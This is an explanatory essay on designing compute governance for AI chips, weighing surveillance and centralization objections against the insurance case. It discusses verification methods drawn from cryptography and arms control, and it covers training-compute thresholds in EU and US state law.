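# Designing compute governance that limits surveillance and central control

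## What compute governance does and why its critics fear it

Compute governance means rules on AI chips, data centres and their use that aim to monitor, limit or stop AI development. "Compute" is short for computing power. Companies install these specialised chips by the thousand in data centres and use them for training, which builds or changes an AI model, and inference, which runs a finished model to produce answers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews a few such rules that governments have already tried. The United States began to restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer). An American executive order of 2023 required developers to report very large training runs, until a second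 order revoked it in January 2025. The European and American thresholds both rely on figures that developers report themselves. Current proposals would go further by adding chip registers, checks on what the chips compute and, in some versions, a way to stop them remotely.

### Why chips offer a handle on AI

Much of the later debate starts from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), a paper by nineteen authors from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. AI development needs data, algorithms and compute, and the first two are easy to copy. A government can do little to recall a published algorithm; the United States tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. A chip, by contrast, sits in one place and does one party's work at a time.

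The paper names four properties that follow from this or add to it. Large clusters of AI chips are detectable, because 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and need a large building. Chips are excludable, because whoever holds them can cut off a user's access. They are quantifiable, because an inspector can count them and knows how fast each model runs. Finally, very few firms make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020, the Dutch firm ASML was the only maker of the lithography machines TSMC depends on, and Nvidia designed over 90% of the graphics processors in data centres. Those shares are several years old, but the argument holds as long as there are still few makers.

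A satellite can photograph a data centre, though perhaps not one underground or inside a factory, but the photograph doesn't show the workload, the computing job the chips are running. Most large data centres also do work unrelated to AI. Anyone who wants to know what a data centre is running has to ask the operator or install instruments in the building, and this step raises the worry about surveillance.

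Sastry and colleagues sort the uses of compute governance into visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility means knowing who is developing what. Cloud companies might report customers who rent very large amounts of computing, or an international register might record each AI chip as it changes hands. Allocation steers chips towards some projects and away from others. Examples include subsidised computing for universities, export controls and, more drastically, a public reserve that buys up chips and releases them slowly to limit the pace of the whole field.

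Enforcement means preventing or punishing breaches of a rule, and hardware might do some of this. A chip could carry a licence that a regulator renews periodically, and slow down or stop when the licence lapses. Or a large training run could start only after several parties had approved it, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one authorised person to unlock them. The paper calls these technical forms of enforcement highly speculative, and its authors differ widely on which of the measures, if any, they would want.

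### The insurance argument

Nobody knows how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe. It may be easy enough that elaborate controls on chips prove a waste, or so hard that the only sound course is to hold development back until researchers understand the systems better. A government that discovers late that it needs to hold development back cannot get the tools to do so quickly. Ansari, relying on an estimate by Aarne and colleagues, gives 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms and about four more years to get enough of the new chips into use. Chipmaking may not stay concentrated for the five and a half to eight years this would take in total.

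Some people therefore want compute governance ready before it is needed. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) makes this case. It comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that considers catastrophe highly likely on the present course. The team favours an eventual worldwide halt to frontier-scale development, meaning development on the scale that produces the most capable models of the day. But it argues that people who disagree on whether a halt will ever be wise can still agree that humanity should be able to carry one out. Someone who doubts that AI will escape human control may want the same capacity to guard against terrorists or a destabilising contest between great powers. On this view, a regime should be judged by its insurance value, meaning how much it would help to detect, limit or stop dangerous AI development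 in time if that became necessary.

The case for regulating training rests on two further premises. First, governments mostly deal with harmful products after the fact, through fines and liability. Sastry and colleagues accept that this is often the better way, but it fails when the harm is so large that no one could pay for it. Second, rules on the use of finished models come too late for the worst cases, because a thief can run a stolen model on a small number of chips that no regulator will find. Regulators can detect the activity during training, when it is still large.

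Unlike an insurance policy, a standing power to watch and stop computing can itself do harm, whether or not AI ever becomes dangerous. How much harm depends on who holds that power. The MIRI team partly concedes this. In its comparison of four possible futures, it rates loss of control, misuse and war as low risks under its preferred plan, but it rates the risk of a bad "lock-in", such as a lasting worldwide authoritarian regime, as medium. That is no better than its rating for the light-touch approach it rejects.

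### The surveillance objection

Function creep is the spread of a power or tool beyond its original purpose. *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* (Vipra, 2024) gives the example of facial recognition, which police forces may acquire to find missing children and soon use for mass surveillance. Similarly, chips that report on their use and obey remote commands would let a government monitor and shut down any computing it found inconvenient, which could include the ordinary business of a company whose competitor it prefers. Vipra intends the argument to hold even if engineers solve the problems of data security and privacy, because it concerns the power these chips would give governments rather than the risk of a leak.

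*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites Vipra as having shown that creep is likely rather than speculative, but Vipra's article offers only one case from policing and a plausible mechanism. To judge how often creep happens, we would need to look at the record of other surveillance powers. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), who are on the other side of the debate, also acknowledge the risk. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a catalogue of research that might help regulators, they admit that hardware that makes the largest models visible could also be used to spy unreasonably on people doing legitimate work.

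Compute governance could also expose trade secrets, a risk Sastry and colleagues describe in some detail. A regulator that collects reports on every large training run has information about the whole field that spies and competitors would pay well for. Even the amount of computing used to build a model is sensitive, because a rival could use it to estimate the cost of catching up. Officials also take their knowledge with them when they change jobs. A leak could spread the capabilities the rules are meant to contain.

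AI users have the most to lose from compute governance. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong in July 2026, makes their case against Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China jointly regulate AI chips. It objects that the plan would give governments physical access to the data passing through AI data centres, as readable text. If people use AI to run businesses, design products and plan election campaigns, then access to inference is access to nearly everything. The plan does provide for "zero data retention", under which an AI company stores neither the questions nor the answers. But according to the critique, it caps fully private consumer inference at the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips worldwide. A middle tier of 100 million gets the protection only with some probability, and inference without the protection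 is capped at 100 billion. The fully private share is about one millionth of the total.

The critic's second complaint is that nothing holds governments to their promise of privacy. The plan has elaborate deterrents against quitting the agreement but none against reading citizens' conversations, so a government could keep the monitoring and drop the privacy. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, replied that the prospects for surveillance look worse under the alternatives, which leave fewer companies and countries at the frontier, and that the plan would still work with far more private inference. Another reader asked whether the American government can already, in theory, read any conversation with a model on a large company's servers. A good answer in the LessWrong discussion of the critique was that the government currently has to compel a company to hand over records and give a reason,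 which leaves someone in a position to refuse or complain. A tap requires neither a company's compliance nor a reason.

### The centralization objection

Even if the privacy problem were completely solved, a regulator who learned nothing about anyone's work could still decide who may do it. The centralization objection is that whoever controls the chips controls AI, and it has three versions, depending on who controls them.

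Vipra's main concern is control by a state, the United States. All of the most advanced AI chips depend on American technology, so the United States could make built-in controls a condition of export and impose them on other countries without their consent. Those countries could not verify whether it was making unmonitored chips for itself or keeping a back door into the monitoring. Chipmakers could also gain control. If a chip runs only under a temporary licence, the seller can keep deciding what the buyer may do with it after the sale. Vipra compares this with the software locks on films and music, which tied customers to one provider and helped to concentrate those markets.

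Compute governance could also give power to companies that the rules happen to favour. *The Open-Weight Paradox* warns that controls belonging to a single vendor or country would entrench the leading firms, and it calls for open technical standards as a condition of having the controls at all. Sastry and colleagues add the risk of regulatory capture, in which companies use the regulator for their own ends. They also note that sharing the controls does not remove the problem, because requiring several parties to approve a training run stops any one of them from acting alone but lets each of them block the others.

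A few companies already control the chip supply, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* acknowledges this in describing hardware governance as moving the concentration to a new place. Sastry and colleagues observe that these companies do not seem to have used their position for political ends. A regime of controls, however, would give someone both the means to do so and a legal basis for it.

A commenter on *Is it Actually a Deal?* argued that any plan for handling the dangers of AI while spreading power has an otherwise identical variant in which the people carrying it out keep the power, and that those people will always prefer the variant. Kokotajlo answered that concentration comes in degrees, and that a group of governments, some of them democratic, is much less bad than one dictator. Taken literally, the commenter's argument is too strong, since it would also imply that no constitution could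 ever have held. But it does show designers why a safeguard that a government can quietly remove, leaving the rest of the system working, is worth less than one whose removal would break the system or alert the other parties.

Vipra also argues that controls give China and other countries a reason to build their own chip industries. If those countries succeed, the controls would no longer restrain the development they were meant to govern, but whoever runs them would keep power over everyone who still uses the controlled chips. The public would then bear the burden of the controls without the protection they were meant to provide. Vipra was writing in May 2024 against controls that the United States might impose alone. A regime run jointly with other countries would weaken the incentive to build separate chip industries, but it would not by itself limit function creep.

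### Are chips like controlled medicines?

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks most of this is overblown. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (July 2026), he compares the chip rules of Plan A with the American rules for potentially addictive medicines such as Xanax. The factories that make the pills and the pharmacies that buy them must register with the government and accept inspections, and the pharmacies must also show that they are secure against theft. Nobody thinks this has produced a police state. A month's supply of Xanax costs about $14, and the main burdens are paperwork and occasional shortages. He argues that AI chips should be easier to regulate, because there are fewer factories and bigger companies own them. His rough guess is that the rules would move the industry from the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries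 for annoyance and otherwise change little.

The comparison with medicines holds well for registration, inspection and permission to resell, but it fails for two items on Alexander's list. The first is an off switch. Under Plan A, chips in data centres would eventually carry software that lets either the United States or China halt them at any time. Medicines have no equivalent, since a regulator can close a factory but the pills people already have still work. The second is a requirement that data centres training AI prove they run the code they claim to run.

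As Alexander mentions, prescriptions go into a database that every doctor in the state can consult, and a list of someone's medicines reveals a good deal about that person. But that database records purchases, while a record of workloads could hold the content of a person's thinking or a company's plans. Alexander's list applies the duty of proof only to data centres that train models, and the critics doubt that the instruments would stay limited to those facilities.

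Alexander's comparison also depends on his choice of drug. American drug law covers cocaine as well as Xanax, and he says himself that the cocaine ban led to no-knock raids and street searches. Whether chip rules would be enforced like the rules on Xanax or the ban on cocaine depends on how hard people try to evade them, and smugglers were already getting AI chips past American export controls when Sastry and colleagues wrote.

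His argument is stronger when he asks critics to name particular harms. By his account, the American government quietly adopted several chip rules in January 2026, including one that requires chipmakers to check their customers' identities, and the people who call Plan A dystopian did not object. He is right to call this inconsistent, though one intrusion does not make the next one harmless. The particular harms are a remote switch and instruments that can read what people compute, and his analogy leaves out both.

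### Five guardrails and the tasks they set

Sastry and colleagues defend compute governance but accept much of both objections. They propose five guardrails, each of which leaves some design questions open.

1. Leave out small-scale computing and chips that are not for AI. By the authors' estimate, data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022 and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. The designer has to draw the boundary in numbers, and to plan for ordinary hardware becoming good enough to cross it.
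2. Use practices and technologies that preserve privacy. Ideally the regulator would receive a single bit of information, compliant or not. The task is to write down the compliance claim, which is the exact statement to check, and then to keep collateral information, meaning whatever the checker learns beyond the answer, as small as possible.
3. Control computing in advance only where penalties afterwards would be useless. For each power, the designer must name the harm that justifies it, and drop the power if there is none.
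4. Review the thresholds and lists of controlled technology at least once a year. The authors point out that old rules can be too loose as well as too strict, so a review may enlarge the regime. Someone has to settle who may enlarge it and what happens if the review never takes place.
5. Surround every control with substantive and procedural safeguards, in statute where possible. The substantive ones limit which controls a regulator may use, which information it may demand and from whom. The procedural ones include judicial review, whistleblower protection, internal inspectors and public reports. Here the task is to decide who holds each power and who can overrule them.

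The fifth guardrail relies on courts and inspectors, so it is weakest against a government that ignores them, which is also where the critics' case is strongest. The examples given for it are all domestic. Limits built into the technology itself might hold for longer against a government that ignores courts, which is one reason the second guardrail matters so much.

### Tools for proving a claim without showing the data

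Below, the prover is the party that shows it follows a rule, and the verifier is the party that checks. Five tools from cryptography and hardware security appear in nearly every proposal.

A commitment is a short code that fixes data without revealing it. The code is usually a hash, the output of a function that turns any file into a string of fixed length, designed so that nobody can feasibly find two files with the same string. Suppose a company hashes its training log every night and sends the hash to an inspector. If the inspector asks a year later for the log of 3 March, the company cannot pass off a doctored version, because its hash would not match. If the hidden data could only be "yes" or "no", the inspector could hash both words and see which one matches, so the company hashes the data together with a long random number and reveals both later. The commitment does not show that the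 log was accurate when the company wrote it.

A digital signature uses a pair of linked keys. The holder of the private key signs a message, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the private key produced the signature and that the message hasn't changed since. A chip containing a private key could sign the message "chip 4471, in service on 3 March". A thief who extracts the key can sign messages that pass the same check.

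Attestation is a signed statement by hardware about its own identity, software or activity. The verifier sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs that number together with a hash of the software it is running. The verifier compares the hash with that of the approved version, and the random number shows that the answer is new. Attestation can reduce the surveillance problem, but it can worsen the problem of central control because it depends on the chipmaker, who typically installs the signing key or vouches for it.

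A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or alter, if the protection holds. A cloud company could load its customer list into one, and a regulator could load a program that compares the list with a register of banned buyers. The program outputs only "match" or "no match", so the regulator never sees the list. The company cannot tamper with the program, and both can use attestation to check which program ran.

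A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In the textbook example, a prover has one red ball and one green ball, otherwise identical, and a colour-blind verifier doubts that they differ. The verifier hides the balls behind their back, swaps them or not, shows them again and asks whether there was a swap. A prover who can see the difference is always right, but one who is bluffing is right only half the time, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the verifier is convinced that the colours differ but still does not know which ball is red.

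In compute governance, a company might commit to the size of each of its training runs and then prove that none exceeds a limit, without disclosing the sizes. Proofs about the training itself are much harder, and Ansari counts them among the least mature of the mechanisms that treaties would need. These proofs also cover only the runs the company lists, so they would not reveal a run it left out.

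## Writing down what must be checked and what must stay hidden

Deciding which statement to prove matters as much as choosing the tool that proves it. The statement has to come from a policy aim, and policy aims are usually vague. For example, a government may want warning before anyone builds a dangerous model. No instrument measures danger, but instruments can estimate how much computing goes into training.

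A simple rule built on that would require developers to declare any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP before it starts. In *Proving the Negative*, Mark Daley (2026) examines almost the same rule as a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Daley is the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, and his article applies the history of arms control to AI.

### From an aim to a claim

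The 10²⁶ rule still has to be turned into a compliance claim. A first draft might read, "From January to March, no training run above 10²⁶ FLOP took place on the registered chips without a prior declaration." The designer must then decide what counts as one run when a company stops training and resumes a month later, whether further training of a finished model adds to the total, and how far ahead a declaration must come. Nuclear inspectors work to similar definitions. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) explains that the International Atomic Energy Agency tries to detect the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material in good time, which commits it to both an amount and a deadline.

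*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. The first is to check that declared work happened as described and has the properties the rule requires. The second is to look for undeclared work, which could take place in a known data centre that does not account for all its computing, or in one the verifier does not know about. The 10²⁶ rule depends mostly on the second task. A verifier needs to learn little about a declared run but something about every other large use of chips, including innocent ones, so much of the burden on privacy falls on people who have nothing to declare.

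Baker and colleagues also warn that a rule can be fully checkable and still miss its aim. Daley describes two ways this could happen to a training-compute threshold. Better algorithms may let a run below the threshold produce a model that the threshold was meant to catch, and reasoning models can gain new abilities from extra computing during inference, without a new training run. He defends training compute as a warning sign for the near term but expects regulators will have to replace it.

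### A ladder of claims

Other rules would need other claims, some of which reveal far more than others. The table lists them roughly from least to most revealing.

| Compliance claim | Least data that could answer it | What the verifier learns anyway |
|---|---|---|
| This chip exists and its registered owner has it | A serial number and a signed reply from the chip | The size of the owner's stock, once the chips add up |
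| The chip is in a permitted country | "Yes" or "no" | Roughly where the chip is |
| This site did at most so much computing | One upper limit for the period | How busy the site may have been |
| The computing was inference only | Evidence that the connections between chips are too slow for training, or a pass or fail on re-run samples | How the operator uses the site |
| This model has a certain property | One test result, and proof that the tested model is the one in use | Something about what the model can do |
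| The work had exactly this content | The code, data, model and conversations | Everything |

The middle column is an ideal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) finds that most of the technical methods need years of research, but that physical access can often replace them. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras now. But an inspector sees the building, while a chip that proved its own location might reveal only the general area. A regime set up before the technical methods are ready will therefore be more intrusive than one set up later.

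Even a modest claim, such as an upper limit on a site's computing, can lead the verifier to seek more revealing data. The verifier might only read the power meter and check the number format that the operator declares. But an operator with hidden work can choose that work's format and data freely, and the meter reading doesn't show which it chose, so the limit is loose. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), the verifier can tighten the limit by rerunning the declared work on its own hardware and measuring the energy used. This requires access to the declared work, which reveals more than the meter reading does.

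Scher and Thiergart describe a check for inference that doesn't require reading any code. An operator would divide its chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections can easily carry text, but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange during a big training run. Inspectors would still have to visit and watch the wiring. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification to pace frontier AI*, points out that inference-only checks could support a worldwide pause on training, while checks on the size of training runs are harder but let some training continue. The 10²⁶ rule permits training, but an inference-only check can still clear the sites that do none, which leaves fewer to examine closely.

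Claims about a model's properties are hard to check from the outside. Inspectors under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty used neutron detectors to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which had an identical first stage. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) observes that a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, give no such outward sign. A verifier therefore has to test the model itself. A trusted execution environment could keep the weights from the tester and the questions from the developer, but Scher and Thiergart caution that the science of such tests is immature, so even a secure and honest "pass" may not mean much. Proving which version of a model is running is more practical, and participants at the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a meeting of over 100 researchers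 and engineers, thought current methods could do it.

Checking compliance with the 10²⁶ rule never requires seeing the full content of anyone's work, but checking a ban on particular uses of AI, such as help with designing a weapon, might, because often only the conversation reveals the use. If a rule requires this much access, its designer should return to the policy aim and look for a claim higher up the table.

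### Four parties to guard against

An operator may hide work. Scher and Thiergart plan for a state with ample resources that splits a prohibited run across many sites, each with perhaps 5,000 chips. Checks that would catch a careless company could easily miss such a run.

A verifier may use inspections to spy. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors searched Iraq for weapons of mass destruction. According to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), the CIA infiltrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

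A thief may break into the verifier's records, or steal a chip's signing key and sell it to someone who could then fake the chip's location.

Finally, a later government may abuse the system by expanding it beyond its original purpose. Baker and colleagues, like Sastry and colleagues, would exempt small-scale computing. They also suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

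A defence against one of these parties may not work against another. Encryption keeps out a thief but not a government that holds the keys, and an inspector's oath of secrecy binds neither of them. Data that nobody collects is safe from the spy, the thief and the future government, but every gap in the data also gives the dishonest operator a way to hide violations. So the list of secrets has to be as specific as the compliance claim. For the 10²⁶ rule, it would include weights, training data and code, customers' conversations, the schedule of training runs and the identity of sites that do military work.

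### Why access that reassures also exposes

Coe and Vaynman modeled this conflict mathematically for two rival states, one of which might arm in secret while the other monitors it. More access makes the monitor more likely to detect cheating. The chance of detection must be high enough that cheating isn't worth the risk, and this minimum rises if the monitored state could arm quickly or gain a great deal by arming. There is also a maximum, above which the monitor has learned so much about its rival's weaknesses that it would rather exploit them than keep the agreement. Suppose the minimum is 60%. If the maximum is 80%, any level in between will support a deal, but if the maximum is 40%, no level of inspection will.

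In the model, a deal is always possible if monitoring reveals only cheating, even when detection is uncertain. Hiding information unrelated to cheating can therefore make an agreement possible when better detection alone could not.

Iraq wanted to keep secret some of what inspectors needed to check. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections, especially of Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that handled both weapons concealment and his personal security. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of weapons. Similarly, a company or state that refuses to open a data centre might be hiding a training run or protecting something unrelated to the rule.

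Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers limited battleships without inspections. The ships took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could count them. Small breaches of the tonnage limits would have gone unnoticed, but they hardly mattered. No such agreement covered air forces, because civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to military production and inspections would have exposed how poorly prepared some countries were.

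Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, trace such differences to two features of a technology: how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian use, and how widely armed forces and the economy use it. When the uses are hard to distinguish and the technology is widespread, it falls into a "dead zone", where inspectors need a lot of access and would see a lot of secrets. Almost no arms-control agreements cover such technologies. AI chips appear to fit this description, but the study left components such as microprocessors out of its data, so the finding applies to them only by analogy. Daley is a little more hopeful, placing frontier-scale computing between missile silos and biotechnology because outsiders can detect a large cluster even though they cannot see its workload.

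The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American defence think tank, rejects the comparison with arms control altogether. It argues that counting and capping suit weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability whose inputs rival states compete over. This is a good objection to a treaty that claims to cap AI capability, but a weaker one to a duty to declare large training runs, because NIPP itself lists computing among those inputs.

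### A yes or no without the design

Warhead inspection is an extreme case of the trade-off. Measuring a nuclear warhead's radiation can confirm that it is genuine, but a detailed measurement would also reveal its design. Engineers have therefore developed information barriers, which are sealed devices in which a detector takes the measurement and a simple computer compares it with an agreed standard. The inspector sees only a light for yes or no. Both sides have to trust the device. The warhead's owner worries that it might store or transmit the measurement, and the inspector worries that someone has rigged it to show "yes".

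The INF negotiations, which Coe and Vaynman recount, depended on a similar idea. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then concluded that it could not accept them itself. It later proposed inspecting a single production facility and devised a sensor for the exit that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. Everyone understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but both governments judged the remaining risks small enough and signed the treaty.

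A trusted execution environment could play the same role in a data centre. But a warhead inspection checks one object once, while the 10²⁶ rule requires checking a whole stock of chips every week, and the combined results of repeated checks can reveal information that a single result does not.

### Daley's three warnings

Daley calls for "filterability". The design should separate the compliance claim from collateral information, both technically and through the institutions that handle the data, rather than rely on inspectors' promises to ignore that information. The inspected party should be able to check what the verifier collected, kept and disclosed. He admits that nobody knows whether this can work against a hostile state. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but not across a whole regime.

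His first warning is the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. His second is that better analysis of monitoring data helps spies as well as inspectors. Suppose a laboratory reports only its total computing for each week, and the totals are 3, 3, 9, 9, 9, 9 and 2. A competitor who has seen none of the workloads can still guess that a large run began in the third week and ended in the sixth, and when a new model might follow. The competitor could infer still more by combining the totals with satellite images, power use and hiring. A state that hands over such totals must also consider what better AI systems will be able to infer from them in ten years.

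The third warning is that politicians, rather than engineers, decide how much verification is adequate. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two governments discussed on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. Both figures were judgements about how much doubt, and how much spying, a government could accept, rather than findings from seismology. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests. Under the 10²⁶ rule, the equivalent questions are how large an undeclared run the verifier must be able to detect, how reliably and how soon.

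Daley argues that these problems make one another worse. Fear of spying restricts access, which leaves doubt. Domestic opponents then use that doubt to demand more access, which renews the fear of spying. His agreement is still hypothetical. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that the dialogue Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 has no verification.

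### What it costs to reveal less

Reporting coarser figures is the simplest remedy. A site could report a range, or only that it stayed below a limit. Some participants at the AViD workshop saw the imprecision of power sensors as an advantage because it reveals less. But rounding also lets sites hide some of their computation. If each site rounds its total to the nearest 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it can do almost 10²⁵ FLOP more than it reports, so eleven sites together could hide a run above the threshold.

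Delaying reports makes information about a laboratory's schedule less useful to competitors, but it also shortens the warning. Daley points out that detecting a run after the developer has trained and copied the model gives no warning. Declarations under the 10²⁶ rule have to come before the run, so only the site totals can be delayed, and the delay must be much shorter than a hidden run. If such a run needs several months, a two-week delay shortens the warning only slightly.

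Deletion limits what a thief or a later government can find, but the verifier can no longer return to old records when a whistleblower comes forward, and the prover cannot be sure that no copy survives. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a partial solution in which the verifier keeps only hashes and times of the traffic entering and leaving a data centre, and the prover must show on request that its declared work matches them. The rule would then have to treat missing records as a failure to prove compliance, because otherwise a guilty operator could avoid detection by discarding them.

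Queries must be limited even when every answer is a single bit. A verifier that can ask whether a total is below any figure it chooses can halve the range of possible totals with each question, and narrow it about a thousandfold with ten. The parties can prevent this by fixing the thresholds and the number of questions in advance. But an operator who knows that the verifier has used up its questions can cheat until the next period, so the verifier must be able to keep some questions in reserve and choose when to ask them. The number of questions has to be negotiated, as it was with three inspections or seven.

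## Limiting the rules to frontier-scale computing

Exempting ordinary computing from the rules is the surest way to keep a regulator out of it. The 10²⁶ rule exempts almost everyone who uses a computer, because their use stays far below that number. How well the exemption protects them depends on what the threshold measures, how high it is and who can change it.

### Five ways to draw the line

Whether a rule applies can depend on the type of chip, the size of a cluster (a group of connected chips), the FLOP in a training run, a developer's spending on computing or a company's revenue.

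| What the line measures | Whom it spares | How to measure it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of chip | Owners of phones, laptops and gaming computers | Read the specification once, at the factory or at sale | A maker can design a chip just below the limit |
| Size of cluster | Small data centres and most universities | Count chips or check the power supply | A developer can split the work among sites, or take longer |
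| FLOP in a training run | Everyone who only runs models or trains small ones | Add up the developer's records | Outsiders cannot see the total |
| Spending on computing | Start-ups, universities and hobbyists | Audit the invoices, with an accounting rule for chips the developer owns | Prices change, and large customers get discounts |
| Company revenue | Small firms, and rich ones with few sales | Read the audited accounts | Revenue says little about danger |

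An inspector can apply a hardware threshold before any training begins, but the rules would then cover a weather service with a large cluster as well as an AI laboratory. The number of operations (FLOP) in a training run is closer to what regulators worry about, but only the developer knows the total. Revenue is the easiest to check, and a revenue threshold is a reasonable way to spare small firms the paperwork, but it is a poor way to find hidden projects because a secret military laboratory, for example, has no revenue.

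### What 10²⁶ FLOP takes

An H100 chip can in theory do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training. In a long training run, chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second is more realistic. At that rate, one chip would do about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days (8.64 million seconds), so doing 10²⁶ operations in that time would take about 29,000 chips.

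The 29,000 chips alone would cost about $1.2 billion at the price of $40,000 each given in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. They would draw roughly 36 megawatts before cooling, based on Sastry and colleagues' figure for 20,000 chips. A developer willing to take a year could finish the same 10²⁶ FLOP run with about 7,900 chips. A rule on cluster size meant to catch every run of that size therefore has to start well below 29,000 chips.

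The table compares this cluster with a university's 500 H100s and with one gaming computer. It assumes the gaming computer performs 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is a high estimate.

| Training run | 29,000 H100s | 500 H100s | One gaming computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 100 days | 16 years | 32,000 years |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 10 days | 19 months | 3,200 years |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1 day | 58 days | 320 years |
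| 10²² FLOP | 14 minutes | 14 hours | 3 years |

At 10²⁶, the exemption is wide. A university that devoted its whole cluster to one run for 100 days would fall short of the threshold by a factor of nearly 60, and the gaming computer by a factor of more than 100,000.

The two lower rows come from a proposal with a different purpose. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty to halt progress towards AI that far exceeds human abilities. The treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require official approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and they think a limit set too high would do far more harm than one set too low. But at 10²² FLOP, an overnight experiment at a university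 would need a permit. The treaty would reach thousands of researchers whom a reporting rule at 10²⁶ would not, so a designer who wants to limit surveillance should first ask whether the policy needs a threshold that low.

### The thresholds now in law

The European Union sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the AI Act, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model trained with more than that in total is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". Its developer must then test it for weaknesses, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a model can also qualify through its capabilities or because the Commission designates it.

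Three American states have set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. California's law, SB 53, has two tiers, according to the unofficial copy in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53*, 2025). Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer" and must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also publish and follow a safety framework. A start-up that has raised billions but sold little could therefore train a model above the threshold and still avoid these heavier duties.

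Developers in California must count the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run. A small firm that adapts someone else's large model appears to stay exempt, because California defines a frontier developer by the computing that the person "has used, or intends to use".

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same two thresholds. It exempts accredited colleges in the state when they do academic research, along with Empire AI, a research computing consortium. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the original law defined a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. An amendment replaced this spending threshold with a revenue threshold, a change that Morrison Foerster's *New York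 Amends the RAISE Act* describes as narrowing the law's scope.

Illinois followed with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the enacted law also combines thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version of the bill from before final passage, would also require yearly independent audits from 2028. Auditors would check whether a company meets its safety duties, but the bill does not direct them to inspect its chips.

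The laws differ more in who can change the thresholds. The European Commission can amend the EU threshold by a delegated act, without new legislation, although the European Parliament and the member states can object. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027 and send recommendations to the Legislature, which alone can adopt them. Officials are to recommend updates in annual reports from 2028 in New York and from 2029 in Illinois. New York's regulator can also write rules to carry out the law, but the clause allowing this does not mention the thresholds.

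California's instructions for the review are worth copying. They require the department to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how complicated the test is, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify the result. A revenue threshold does well on all three criteria. Developers can also tell in advance whether they will cross a FLOP threshold, since they plan large training runs ahead of time, but this is hard for outsiders to verify.

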